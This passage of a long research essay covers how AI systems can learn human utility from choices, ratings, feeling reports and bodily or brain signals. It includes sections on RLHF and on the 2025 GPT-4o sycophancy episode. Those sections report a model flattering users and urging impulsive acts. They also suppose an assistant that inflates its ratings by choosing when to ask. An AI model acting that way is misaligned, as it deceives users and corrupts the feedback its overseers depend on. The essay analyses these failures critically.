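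V(end) concerns what happens after the clip, so people's comparisons of clips include a forecast. A learner that assumes summed reward will attribute the forecast to what happened during the clip. In the example, it would infer that scraping a wall is better than driving freely towards one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the most common method of fine-tuning language models can be derived from either assumption. Engineers could therefore run the same procedure and disagree about what the resulting score means.

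Knox and colleagues also point out that comparing clips of equal length by summed reward leaves the zero point of the scale unknown. The van should reach its destination quickly if each step is worth −1, but drive around forever if each step is worth +1. Adding 2 to every step changes both clips' sums equally, so the comparisons come out the same. Total utility depends on the zero point because it counts neutral time as zero. Someone who compared only 60-second trials of cold water could reveal which was worse, but not whether either was unpleasant. When each clip is a single step, as in much language-model training, comparisons of reward also contain no information about the discount factor.

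### Ratings and later judgements in real use

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

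In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". In its longer account, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. We therefore can't isolate the effect of the thumbs data from this episode. It was also OpenAI that decided the update was a mistake, and the users who had liked it in testing may never have changed their minds.

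*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers used a classifier to flag conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

When the conversation showed signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings were well below average if people had acted against their own values, but above average if they had adopted false beliefs. Some of those who acted against their values had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then written things like "I regretted it instantly". Most of those who adopted false beliefs showed no regret.

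This suggests that later ratings correct only the mistakes people discover. Ratings given in hindsight might teach a model not to write someone's break-up message, but they wouldn't teach it not to endorse a conspiracy theory that the user still believes. The evidence is limited because users chose which conversations to rate. The classifier also detected harmful actions partly through expressions of regret, so the low ratings in that group partly reflect how it was selected.

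Reward models don't necessarily reproduce the pattern in the thumbs data. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. They then selected answers using a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This didn't much change how common harmful deference was.

A cleaner test is to ask the same people to rate the same answers twice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) did this and found a significant change only in people's trust in the answers, which mostly fell. Because the study tested several qualities, that one result (p = .045) could easily be due to chance. The interviews are more informative about why ratings changed. Some people changed theirs after running code that a model had written or trying its suggestions, and others after reading something that reminded them of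 the advice.

People's feelings about a model can also change without any bad advice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create versions that were more or less *relationship-seeking*, meaning warm, self-disclosing and apparently invested in the user, and randomly assigned each participant to one version.

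After the first conversation, people rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people who used the warmer versions became increasingly sad at the end of conversations, and at the end of the month they were more interested in having an AI companion in the future. On average, the warmer versions improved people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but over the month they made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

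Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking. In the terms used here, decision utility seems to have risen while people's evaluations of each conversation fell. They conclude that short-term preferences overstate people's long-run approval of such models. But the warmer versions were still ahead after a month, so the first ratings exaggerated their advantage but got its direction right.

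In the trial, wanting rose while liking fell in 23 percent of participants. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because wanting rose in 68 percent of participants and liking fell in 41 percent, so about 28 percent would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern.

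A month may be too short to see effects on well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion app, twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey, and the link may exist because lonely people keep using companions for longer.

Some newer training methods judge a model's actions partly by their results, which reduces the need for raters. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a model reassesses each of its actions after seeing the recorded result, and training moves its original behaviour towards the reassessment. This suits tasks such as programming, where a failed action usually produces an error message. When a conversation leaves someone feeling worse, there is usually no such record unless somebody asks her.

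## What do reports of feelings add to choice data?

Choices give a learner evidence about d(x) = e(x) + b(x), the sum of enjoyment and error, but not about how the sum divides between the two. Asking people how they feel provides separate evidence about e. What their answers measure depends on when they are asked.

### Asking during an episode or the next day

In *experience sampling*, a phone or other device prompts people at random moments, and they report how they feel right then. Each answer measures instant utility. Because the moments are random, the average answer estimates the average feeling over the whole period, and multiplying it by the length of the period gives an estimate of total utility. For example, a woman who averages 2 on a scale from −5 to 5 during a ten-hour day out has a total of 20 point-hours, if she uses 0 for feeling neither good nor bad.

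Frequent prompts are annoying, and people can't answer them while swimming or driving. *Day reconstruction* avoids these interruptions by asking people to divide the previous day into episodes, such as a commute or a lunch, and rate how they felt during each one. The ratings come from memory, so they measure the remembered utility of short episodes. But people's neglect of duration matters less, because researchers also ask when each episode began and ended and can weight its rating by its length. A 90-minute meeting rated −1 comes to −1.5 point-hours, and a 30-minute walk rated 3 comes to 1.5, so the two cancel out. But a meeting that ended with good news may still be rated too high.

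Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered using day reconstruction in economic appraisals instead of asking people about their preferences. They worried that people forecast their feelings badly. People underestimate how far they will get used to a change and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time.

Many large surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. The answers are closer to remembered utility, because they are overall judgements, though economists often treat them as experienced utility.

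### Estimating the error from a few reports

Reports of feelings are scarcer than choices, so a learner will usually have reports for only some options. Suppose a man spends his free half-hour each evening walking, watching short videos or playing a game on his phone. With β set to 1, his choices show that d is 1 higher for the videos than for the walk, and 1.5 higher for the game than for the walk. When prompted, he rates his walks 6 out of 10 on average and the videos 4, but nobody has asked him about the game.

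To combine the two kinds of data, the learner needs to know k, the number of units of d that one point on the person's rating scale is worth. The learner can find k from a choice in which the person probably makes no error. If he rates a riverside walk two points higher than a walk along the road, and picks it 73 percent of the time, the difference in d is ln(73/27), or about 1, so k is about 0.5.

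The videos are two points worse than the walk, so their e is lower by 1. Since their d is higher by 1, their error must be higher by 2. If the learner assumes that the game involves the same error as the videos, perhaps because both are already in his hand when he sits down, it can fill in the last row:

| Option | d | Report | e | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Videos | 1 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
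| Game | 1.5 | none | −0.5 | 2 (assumed) |

The values of d, e and b are relative to the walk. He chooses the game most often and the walk least often, but he enjoys the walk most.

This conclusion depends on k. For any k, e(game) − e(walk) = 0.5 − 2k, so the game would be better than the walk if k were less than 0.25. The conclusion also depends on the error being the same for both phone activities. If the game's error were only 1, he would enjoy the game more than the walk. Prompting him a few times to report how he feels while he is playing would settle this better than making an assumption.

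We can't tell from the reports whether b is a mistake, because he may play the game to keep in touch with a daughter who lives abroad.

### Comparing people who face different menus

Reports can also help even when people make no errors. A person's choices show which option she prefers on each menu, but not which menu leaves her happiest. Kőszegi and Rabin propose using happiness data to learn this. Once the learner knows k, a report of how happy she is with what she picked from a menu would determine the constant that her choices leave unknown for that menu.

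They warn against comparing people who chose differently from the same menu. Unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs, get divorced and watch television, so a researcher can easily mistake an effect of unhappiness for its cause. The standard economic view of choice makes the comparison even harder to justify. If people choose rationally, those who choose differently must have different tastes. The happiness of someone who picked an apple is then weak evidence of how an apple would suit someone who picked an orange.

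Kőszegi and Rabin recommend comparing the average happiness of everyone who faces one menu of options with that of everyone who faces another. Suppose 30 percent of people smoke in a place that allows it, and smokers rate their happiness at 6 while non-smokers rate theirs at 7.5. The average is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7.5 = 7.05. If people in a similar place with a smoking ban average 6.9, the ban seems to make people less happy, even though smokers are less happy than non-smokers.

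Two studies come close to this design. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) used statistics to identify people who were likely to smoke, and found that they were happier where tobacco taxes were higher. Oreopoulos (2007) studied English teenagers who stayed in school an extra year only because the law changed. Many years later they were happier than they would otherwise have been, although this result doesn't cover how they felt during the extra year.

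A researcher can make these comparisons without deciding whether the smokers or the school-leavers were making a mistake. A machine that decides what to offer people could also make them, by randomly assigning different menus and asking everyone how they feel, including people who ignored the new option.

### Which utility predicts the wish to repeat

Researchers can collect forecasts, reports during an episode and later ratings from the same people, then enter all three into one statistical model to test which best predicts what people want to do next. If only memory matters, then among people who remember a holiday equally fondly, those who enjoyed it more at the time should be no more likely to want to repeat it.

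In *What to Do on Spring Break?* (2003), Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues tested this with 41 American students, whose holidays lasted eight days on average. Two weeks before leaving, and again a few days before, the students predicted how much they would enjoy the trip and how strongly they would feel ten emotions, such as joy and worry. During the trip, they answered the same questions about the present moment when a handheld computer beeped, at seven random times a day. They rated the trip from memory a few days after it ended and again after four weeks. A week later, they rated on a seven-point scale whether they would take the same holiday again, knowing what they now knew.

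The students predicted and remembered both more enjoyment and more unpleasant feelings than they reported during the trip. Wirtz and colleagues suggest that people leave out the neutral stretches when they look forward or back. The wish to repeat the trip correlated weakly with forecasts, more strongly with reports during the trip, and most strongly with memories. When all three were in the model, only memories predicted that wish. Forecasts mattered indirectly, since students who expected a better trip tended to remember it as better than their reports during it would suggest.

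This supports the view that decision utility follows remembered utility, but noisy measurements can produce the same pattern. Suppose the wish to repeat the trip depends only on e, and that the reports during the trip and the later ratings are both imperfect measures of e. Let e have a variance of 1 across students, and let the random error have a variance of 1 in the reports and 0.25 in the later ratings. The best prediction of e then puts a weight of 1/6 on the reports and 4/6 on the later ratings. Memory would look four times as important as experience, and a study of 41 students could easily fail to detect a weight of 1/6.

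Wirtz and colleagues point out that each student's score for the trip itself was an average of dozens of answers, so it should contain less random error than the memory ratings. But averaging doesn't correct for moments that the prompts missed. For most students, the prompts stopped at 10 p.m. or midnight, and the best part of a spring break may come later. An average also doesn't reflect how long a trip lasted, and these trips ranged from four to eleven days.

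The similarity between the questions could also have exaggerated the role of memory. "I was satisfied with this vacation" and "Would you take this same vacation over again?" both ask for an overall verdict, and the students answered them about a week apart. Someone who liked to sound consistent would give similar answers to both. However, the pattern was the same when the researchers used ratings of specific emotions, which makes this explanation less likely. The students also only said what they would do, without having to book another trip.

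Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, argue that people find it hard to learn from experience because their expectations, choices and memories tend to agree with each other. This agreement could also mislead a machine. If a man's choices matched his forecasts and his later ratings, the machine might conclude that he was choosing well, and only reports he made during the experience could show otherwise.

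### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

Larger studies have mostly compared choices with forecasts or with overall satisfaction. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. The surveys used 13 imaginary decisions, such as whether to take a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep or one that paid $140,000 and allowed only six. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied, but some answered only one of these questions.

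The option people said they would choose was also the one they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time, and most of the mismatches were in the same direction. Among the students, 23 percent would choose the better-paid job although they expected to be happier with more sleep, and only 1 percent would do the reverse. In all seven decisions that involved more money, people were more likely to choose the money than to say it would make them happier.

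The researchers also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other things, such as their families' happiness and their sense of purpose. The table shows how much of the variation in choices the answers explain.

| Decision | Own happiness only | With the eleven others |
|---|---|---|
| All ten student decisions | 38% | 41% |
| Apple or orange | 56% | 58% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 24% | 37% |

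Beyond expected enjoyment, sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status added the most to explaining people's choices. A learner that assumes people choose whatever they expect to enjoy will therefore be more accurate about choices of snacks than about choices of careers.

The students seem to regard few of these disagreements as errors. Only 7 percent said that any disagreement between their answers was a mistake, although 23 percent thought they might regret one. The gap between d and p mostly reflects other things that people care about.

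The 83 percent figure depends on which decisions the researchers picked. Some people in Denver saw the same decision with three different salaries. At any one salary, about 12 percent would choose the option they expected to make them less happy, but 22 percent would do so for at least one of the three.

Benjamin and colleagues also checked for the problems that complicate the spring-break study. To correct for random error, they had 230 students take the survey twice. The correction increased the weight on own happiness, but the other main considerations still mattered. The average gap between the share who would choose an option and the share who expected it to make them happier was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when different people answered them. Seeing both questions may therefore have led people to exaggerate the difference. Considerations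 that came earlier in the list also received more weight.

The job choices in that study were hypothetical. *Back to Bentham, Should We?* (Akay, Bargain and Jara, 2017) used real decisions about work from a long-running survey of British households. For an earlier version of the study, the World Database of Happiness lists a sample of 5,501 single adults surveyed between 1996 and 2008. These adults rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7.

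Researchers can estimate how much income people would give up for more free time from the hours they choose to work. They can also estimate this trade-off from satisfaction ratings, by comparing how satisfaction varies with income and with working hours. The two estimates can be compared directly because each is a rate of exchange between income and leisure. Akay and his co-authors found that the estimates were very similar on average, and that most people's decisions were consistent with maximising their reported well-being.

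The estimates differed for some groups. A man in poor health, or in a town with few jobs, may work less than he would like, so his hours reflect both what he wanted and what he could get. Differences of this kind don't indicate an error, but others may. The researchers suggest that some people exaggerate the importance of whatever they focus on.

The overall agreement between satisfaction ratings and choices is also weaker evidence about feelings than it first appears. Akay and colleagues describe the ratings as experienced utility, but if both the ratings and the choices follow people's overall evaluations of their lives, they could agree and still differ from how people feel from day to day.

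### Letting choices set the weights on feelings

*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) uses reports of feelings to value situations that a person can't choose. Its example is Norma, a version of Kőszegi and Rabin's reluctant sharer, who always splits money equally with her friend to avoid guilt. She would also feel guilty asking for all of it, but she would be happiest if someone else gave it all to her without her asking.

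If asked about her feelings, Norma might report guilt, pride and financial satisfaction. Combining these into one number requires a rule, which her feelings don't provide. Bernheim and colleagues derive the rule from choices. They ask people how each option would make them feel, find the weights on those feelings that best predict what people choose, and apply the weights to situations in which somebody else decides.

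Here is a made-up version for Norma, with a weight of 1 on financial satisfaction and −1 on guilt:

| Situation | Financial satisfaction | Guilt | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norma keeps everything | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Norma splits it equally | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A computer gives her everything | 8 | 0 | 8 |

She chooses the equal split over keeping everything, but the computer's decision would suit her best.

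The researchers applied the method in an online experiment with 2,740 participants, who divided money between themselves and another person or had a computer do it. By this measure, people were better off with a given division when the computer picked it, even if it was the fairer one. This benefit was larger for the less equal division, so ordinary choices made people's preference for equality look stronger than it was and could even indicate the opposite of what they preferred. But when participants learned that the computer had picked from two possible divisions, they no longer benefited from having it pick the less equal one. Knowing about the alternative seems to have made them less happy with their share.

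Self-reported happiness and satisfaction ranked some situations differently from the fitted weights. Other feelings also helped predict choices, even after the researchers accounted for happiness and satisfaction. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that neither happiness nor satisfaction is enough to judge how well off someone is.

Their method still doesn't recover experienced utility. People reported what they expected to feel, so the inputs can contain forecasting errors. The weights also reflect any mistakes in the choices. If a man gives money too much weight when he makes choices, the fitted weight on money will be too high.

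### Can researchers average the answers?

All these methods treat answers on a scale as numbers. Suppose everyone in one town says they are "pretty happy". In another town, 20 percent say "not too happy", 50 percent "pretty happy" and 30 percent "very happy". If we score the answers 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 2 and 2.1, so the second town looks happier. But the answers give only an order. If the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is twice as big as the next step, we could score the answers 0, 2 and 3, and the averages become 2 and 1.9.

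The function v in Kahneman and colleagues' formula for total utility allows for this. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that the problem is worse when researchers compare groups, because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. If 60 percent of rich people and 50 percent of poor people say they are happy, the happy poor might be much happier than the happy rich. Without further assumptions, a two-answer survey can rank the groups only if everyone in one group says "happy" and everyone in the other says "unhappy".

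Researchers usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, but this settles which group is happier on average only if both curves have exactly the same spread. Suppose happiness h has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 in the first group, and a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.6 in the second. Replacing h with exp(h) keeps everyone in the same order, so it fits the survey answers equally well. The averages become exp(1 + 0.5) = 4.5 and exp(0.8 + 0.8) = 5.0, which puts the second group ahead. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions that would allow groups to be ranked without such assumptions.

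One reply is that the steps on these scales may be close enough to equal. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close they are, since small departures might make no practical difference. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tried to find out in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. They measure unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by its largest possible value. Unevenness is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole range. In the example of the two towns, the scores 0, 2 and 3 have an unevenness of 0.33, and the ranking reverses once the first step is large enough to push unevenness above 0.2.

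Their experiments suggest that people's scales are only slightly uneven. They then re-analysed over 28,000 estimated effects from 73 published papers on well-being. A plausible amount of unevenness could reverse the direction of about 25 percent of the effects, and an unlimited amount could reverse about 60 percent. Effects with strong statistical support were much harder to reverse. They found that asking about life satisfaction on a continuous scale gave almost the same results as offering a few separate answers, so differences between people who give the same answer may matter less than Bond and Lang feared.

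But even a little unevenness could greatly change the relative size of two effects, such as those of unemployment and income. The trade-off between income and leisure in the British study depends on relative size, as does the comparison between the walk and the phone game. To conclude that the man enjoys walking more than watching videos, a learner needs only the order of his ratings. To compare the walk with the game, it also needs the size of the difference. Comparing medians would avoid the problem for groups, because stretching a scale never changes which group has the higher median. But total utility is a sum, so a median can't replace it.

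### Using the time people take to answer

Liu and Netzer (2023) propose in *Happy Times* that surveys record how quickly people answer questions about their happiness. Someone who feels wonderful will click "happy" faster than someone who is only just happy, so response times contain information about how happiness varies among people who give the same answer.

In a survey with two possible answers, "happy" and "unhappy", researchers can conclude that the rich are happier than the poor if, at every moment after the question appears, the share who have answered "happy" is at least as high among the rich and the share who have answered "unhappy" is no higher. If 60 percent of the rich and 50 percent of the poor eventually say "happy", but a larger share of the poor say so within two seconds, the poor may include more very happy people, so researchers can't tell which group is happier.

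Liu and Netzer tested the idea in an online survey of about 8,000 people. To adjust for how quickly each person generally answers, they used the time that person took to state their marital status. After each main question, a follow-up asked people to be more precise. Those who went on to say "very happy" had answered the first question faster than those who went on to say "moderately happy". The same pattern appeared in all 28 comparisons of this kind, and 25 were statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

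With two possible answers, the method could rank average satisfaction with work and social life for every pair of groups compared. For overall happiness, it could rank only some pairs. With three possible answers it never worked, because a slow "neither happy nor unhappy" could come from someone close to either of the other answers. A system that can record response times might therefore learn more from two possible answers than from a longer scale. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends the approach to other hidden quantities, such as how much people would pay for something.

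### Different scales and strategic answers

Even if the steps on a happiness scale are equal, one person's 6 may be another person's 8. The World Happiness Report ranked Finland first in 2023, with an average of 7.8 out of 10. *A Happy Probability* notes that such rankings assume a 10 means the same to a Finn as to an American. Some people may also give only a few favourite numbers instead of using the whole scale, and *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) describes a method by Barrington-Leigh (2018) that allows for this.

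A learner can avoid some of the problems caused by people using rating scales differently by comparing each person's answers only with that person's other answers. If a woman rates everything two points too high, the difference between her ratings of two activities is still right. But if she spreads her answers over twice as many points as her neighbour does, her ratings need a different scaling factor, k, which may change over the years. Some of this variation may cancel out in group averages. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that differences in how people space the steps on the scale had little to do with anything else recorded about them.

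People also have a reason to misreport their feelings once a system acts on their answers. For example, if an assistant plans a couple's weekends by choosing whichever activity has the higher total rating, either partner could exaggerate their ratings to get the activity they prefer.

| | Hiking | Museum |
|---|---|---|
| His enjoyment | 8 | 6 |
| Her enjoyment | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 13 |

If both give honest ratings, they go to the museum. If he rates museums at 4 instead of 6, the museum's total falls to 11 and they go hiking. He now chooses his rating to influence what the assistant does next, so it reflects his decision utility instead of how he felt at the museum. She can do the same, and after a few weekends the assistant may have little reliable information about either of them.

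The incentive is weaker when a system pools answers from thousands of people, because no single answer changes much, but a personal assistant doesn't pool answers this way. An assistant rewarded for high ratings could also distort them, for instance by asking the man for ratings at the summit but never on the muddy climb. Asking at random times that the assistant doesn't control would prevent this, but the man could still lie, which is one reason to look for signals that don't depend on reports.

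## What do bodily and brain signals add?

A bodily signal could, in principle, record instant utility every second without requiring the person to answer questions or remember anything. For example, a machine that detected the amnesic man's gasp could have identified the faulty toaster, although his choices never revealed which one it was.

Most signals are harder to interpret than a gasp, because the body responds to many things besides how good a moment feels, including desire.

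### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how experiments on rats changed their minds.

The researchers needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on what a rat chose to eat. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that tests in which an animal has to approach its food measure motivation as well as pleasure. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. So the researchers put a sweet solution directly into a rat's mouth and recorded its facial reaction.

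Drugs that block dopamine didn't reduce the rats' reactions to sweetness. The researchers then destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in two of the brain regions involved. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward voluntarily, but they still licked their lips normally when they tasted something sweet. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, so their reactions weren't just fixed reflexes. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without increasing their signs of pleasure.

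Robinson and Berridge call the motivational pull of a reward "wanting" and the pleasure reaction "liking". There is evidence that the two can occur separately in people too. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they show little interest in getting them. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and insisted they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

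A learner that saw only the button presses would assign the cocaine a higher utility, although the users reported no pleasure from it. Addiction can widen this gap between wanting and liking. According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive in vulnerable people, so their wanting can grow for years while their liking stays the same or falls. As their wanting grew, the learner would assign the drug a higher utility.

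Much of this evidence comes from animals, and a rat could lick its lips without feeling the pleasure a person would. The taste test also has no equivalent for an evening with friends.

The distinction between wanting and liking still matters when researchers try to measure utility from brain signals. Dopamine neurons often respond more strongly to a cue that predicts a reward than to the reward itself, whereas liking depends on a small and fragile circuit, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists the places where stimulation increases liking, and one is a corner of the nucleus accumbens, which the dopamine system also supplies. Researchers who averaged a scanner's readings across the whole nucleus accumbens could easily mistake wanting for liking.

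### Predicting choices from brain activity

Economists have tried using brain activity to fill gaps in choice data. Smith, Camerer and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, recorded people's neural responses to options while they weren't making a decision. They fitted a model linking these responses to choices, then used it to predict choices between new items and choices by new groups of people. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible.

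This method recovers decision utility because the researchers fit the model to choices, so it gives the most weight to the brain activity that best predicts them. If the cocaine users' choices followed wanting, a model fitted to those choices would learn to detect wanting, and its predictions would favour the cocaine button. Recording people when they aren't choosing extends d to options they have never had the chance to choose, but it doesn't remove the error b.

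### Machines rewarded by bodily signals

Other researchers have used bodily signals to train machines directly. In an early example, McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, asked four people to drive through a simulated maze for about 20 minutes each while a sensor on one finger measured their pulse. When someone is frightened, the body diverts blood away from the skin and the pulse wave shrinks. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from what the driver could see. They then gave a self-driving agent the reward

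λ·r + (1 − λ)·c,

where r is the reward for the task, such as driving fast, and c is the predicted pulse size, which is higher when a driver would be calmer.

For example, suppose speeding past a wall has r = 1 and c = 0.2, while driving past slowly has r = 0.3 and c = 0.8. With λ = 0.9, speeding earns 0.92 and driving slowly earns 0.35. With λ = 0.25, speeding earns 0.40 and driving slowly earns 0.675.

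Agents trained with a mixture of the two rewards learned faster than those trained on the task alone, and learned to avoid collisions sooner. A value of λ around 0.25 worked well. When the reward depended almost entirely on calm, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. The pulse network also worked better than a simple reward for keeping away from walls, so it had probably learned something about dangerous driving beyond distance from walls.

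McDuff and Kapoor describe the signal as a marker of high arousal, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. Someone enjoying a roller coaster might have the same small pulse wave as a driver about to crash. The signal also partly reflects a forecast. In one recording, the pulse wave began to shrink before the car hit the wall. The fear is unpleasant in itself, so it belongs in e, but its strength depends on what the driver expects to happen.

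Facial expressions can show more directly whether an event was good or bad. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, but nobody asked them to teach it. A neural network learned to infer from their faces which kind of event had just happened.

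The six researchers first tried the task themselves, ranking the three events from viewers' faces without knowing which was which. On average they ordered about 60 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the best researcher got 78 percent right. The trained network also did significantly better than chance. In live tests with ten new viewers, the taxi used their reactions to update its estimates of the rewards, and in nine of the ten sessions it scored better than a taxi driving at random. The network could also help rank a robot's attempts at sorting rubbish, a task it had not been trained on.

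These results depend on the researchers knowing what the viewers wanted. Cui and colleagues paid the viewers according to the taxi's score, and so could assume that a pleased face meant more points. When someone watches a household robot, nobody knows the rewards in advance, and a smile may mean amusement or frustration.

More recent work has used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people see something go unexpectedly wrong, their brains involuntarily produce a characteristic wave called an *error-related potential*. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used these waves as extra feedback for a seven-jointed robot arm that had to reach past obstacles. The arm learned faster than one rewarded only for completing the task, and with some weightings of the feedback it also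 succeeded more often.

Earlier systems mostly treated the wave as a yes-or-no signal, which wastes information, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025). Many also needed separate calibration for each user. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), as in the pulse experiment, a network learns to predict the brain's response, here from road images. The prediction becomes part of a driving agent's reward, so no one has to be recorded while the machine is in use.

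An error wave shows that something struck the observer as wrong. This is useful for teaching a robot, but it doesn't measure how she feels. She would produce no error wave for a failure she couldn't see, and might produce one when the robot took an unfamiliar but better route.

### How closely signals follow feelings

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence and found that smiles are much more weakly linked to happiness, and scowls to anger, than many people assume. It cites an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the intensity of the expected expression had an average correlation of .32 with measures of the emotion. People made the expected face in only about 19 percent of emotional episodes.

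They also make these faces at other times. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave the kind of smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than how happy he said he was.

To interpret a smile, a learner needs to know how often people smile when they aren't happy, which most studies don't report. Suppose a woman is happy 30 percent of the time and smiles in 19 percent of her happy moments. If she smiles in 5 percent of her other moments, a smile raises the chance that she is happy from 30 to 62 percent. If she also smiles in 19 percent of her other moments, a smile provides no information about whether she is happy.

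Other bodily responses don't identify emotions reliably either. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating. Emotions changed these responses, but no emotion had a distinct pattern, and responses varied a great deal within each emotion. How researchers induced the emotion explained little of this variation.

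However, to estimate instant utility, a learner only needs to measure how good or bad the moment feels, not distinguish anger from fear. Siegel and colleagues deliberately left how good or bad emotions feel for a separate analysis. Some signals may be better suited to measuring this than others. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* links heart rate, facial activity and the strength of a person's startle reflex to whether a feeling is positive or negative, and links sweating and pupil size to arousal.

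Averaging can also make a weak signal useful. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports that facial reactions to 2,185 videos very accurately predicted the average feelings each video produced, although individuals' expressions varied widely. Such averages would help a company decide which of two films people enjoy more. A learner serving one person could instead average many readings of that person doing the same activity.

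Suppose a single reading correlates .32 with how good an activity feels. If the errors in different readings are unrelated, the average of 100 readings correlates .96. But if half of the error variance comes from errors that repeat in every reading, perhaps because the person always smiles politely in company, the correlation cannot exceed about .43, however many readings are averaged.

### The calibration problem

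To use a signal, a learner has to translate its readings into levels of feeling, usually by comparing them with reports or choices. To see how much this comparison matters, suppose that the man who spends his evenings walking, watching videos or playing a game on his phone now wears a sensor, and that its readings are linearly related to whatever the learner uses to calibrate them.

| Activity | Sensor reading | d from choices | Report | Estimate calibrated on choices | Estimate calibrated on reports |
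|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Videos | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Game | 5 | 1.5 | none | 1.5 | 3 |

The same sensor readings make the game his best activity if we calibrate the sensor on choices, but his worst if we calibrate it on reports. The sensor may be measuring arousal or wanting, and more readings wouldn't show which calibration to trust.

Barrett and colleagues describe a similar problem in emotion research. To test whether a scowl expresses anger, a scientist needs some other way of knowing that the person is angry. Every available method relies on human judgement, and the most common is to ask the person. A correlation between faces and emotions therefore shows how far different judgements agree, not how accurate they are.

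Kahneman and colleagues suggest a partial solution. Different measures of feeling correlate imperfectly, but researchers can use what they have in common to define instant utility, without treating any one measure as the truth. Here is a made-up example with three measures. Suppose live reports correlate .40 with a pulse signal and .30 with a facial signal, and the two signals correlate .24 with each other. If the measures have only one underlying quantity in common, the squared correlation between reports and that quantity is

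.40 × .30 / .24 = .50,

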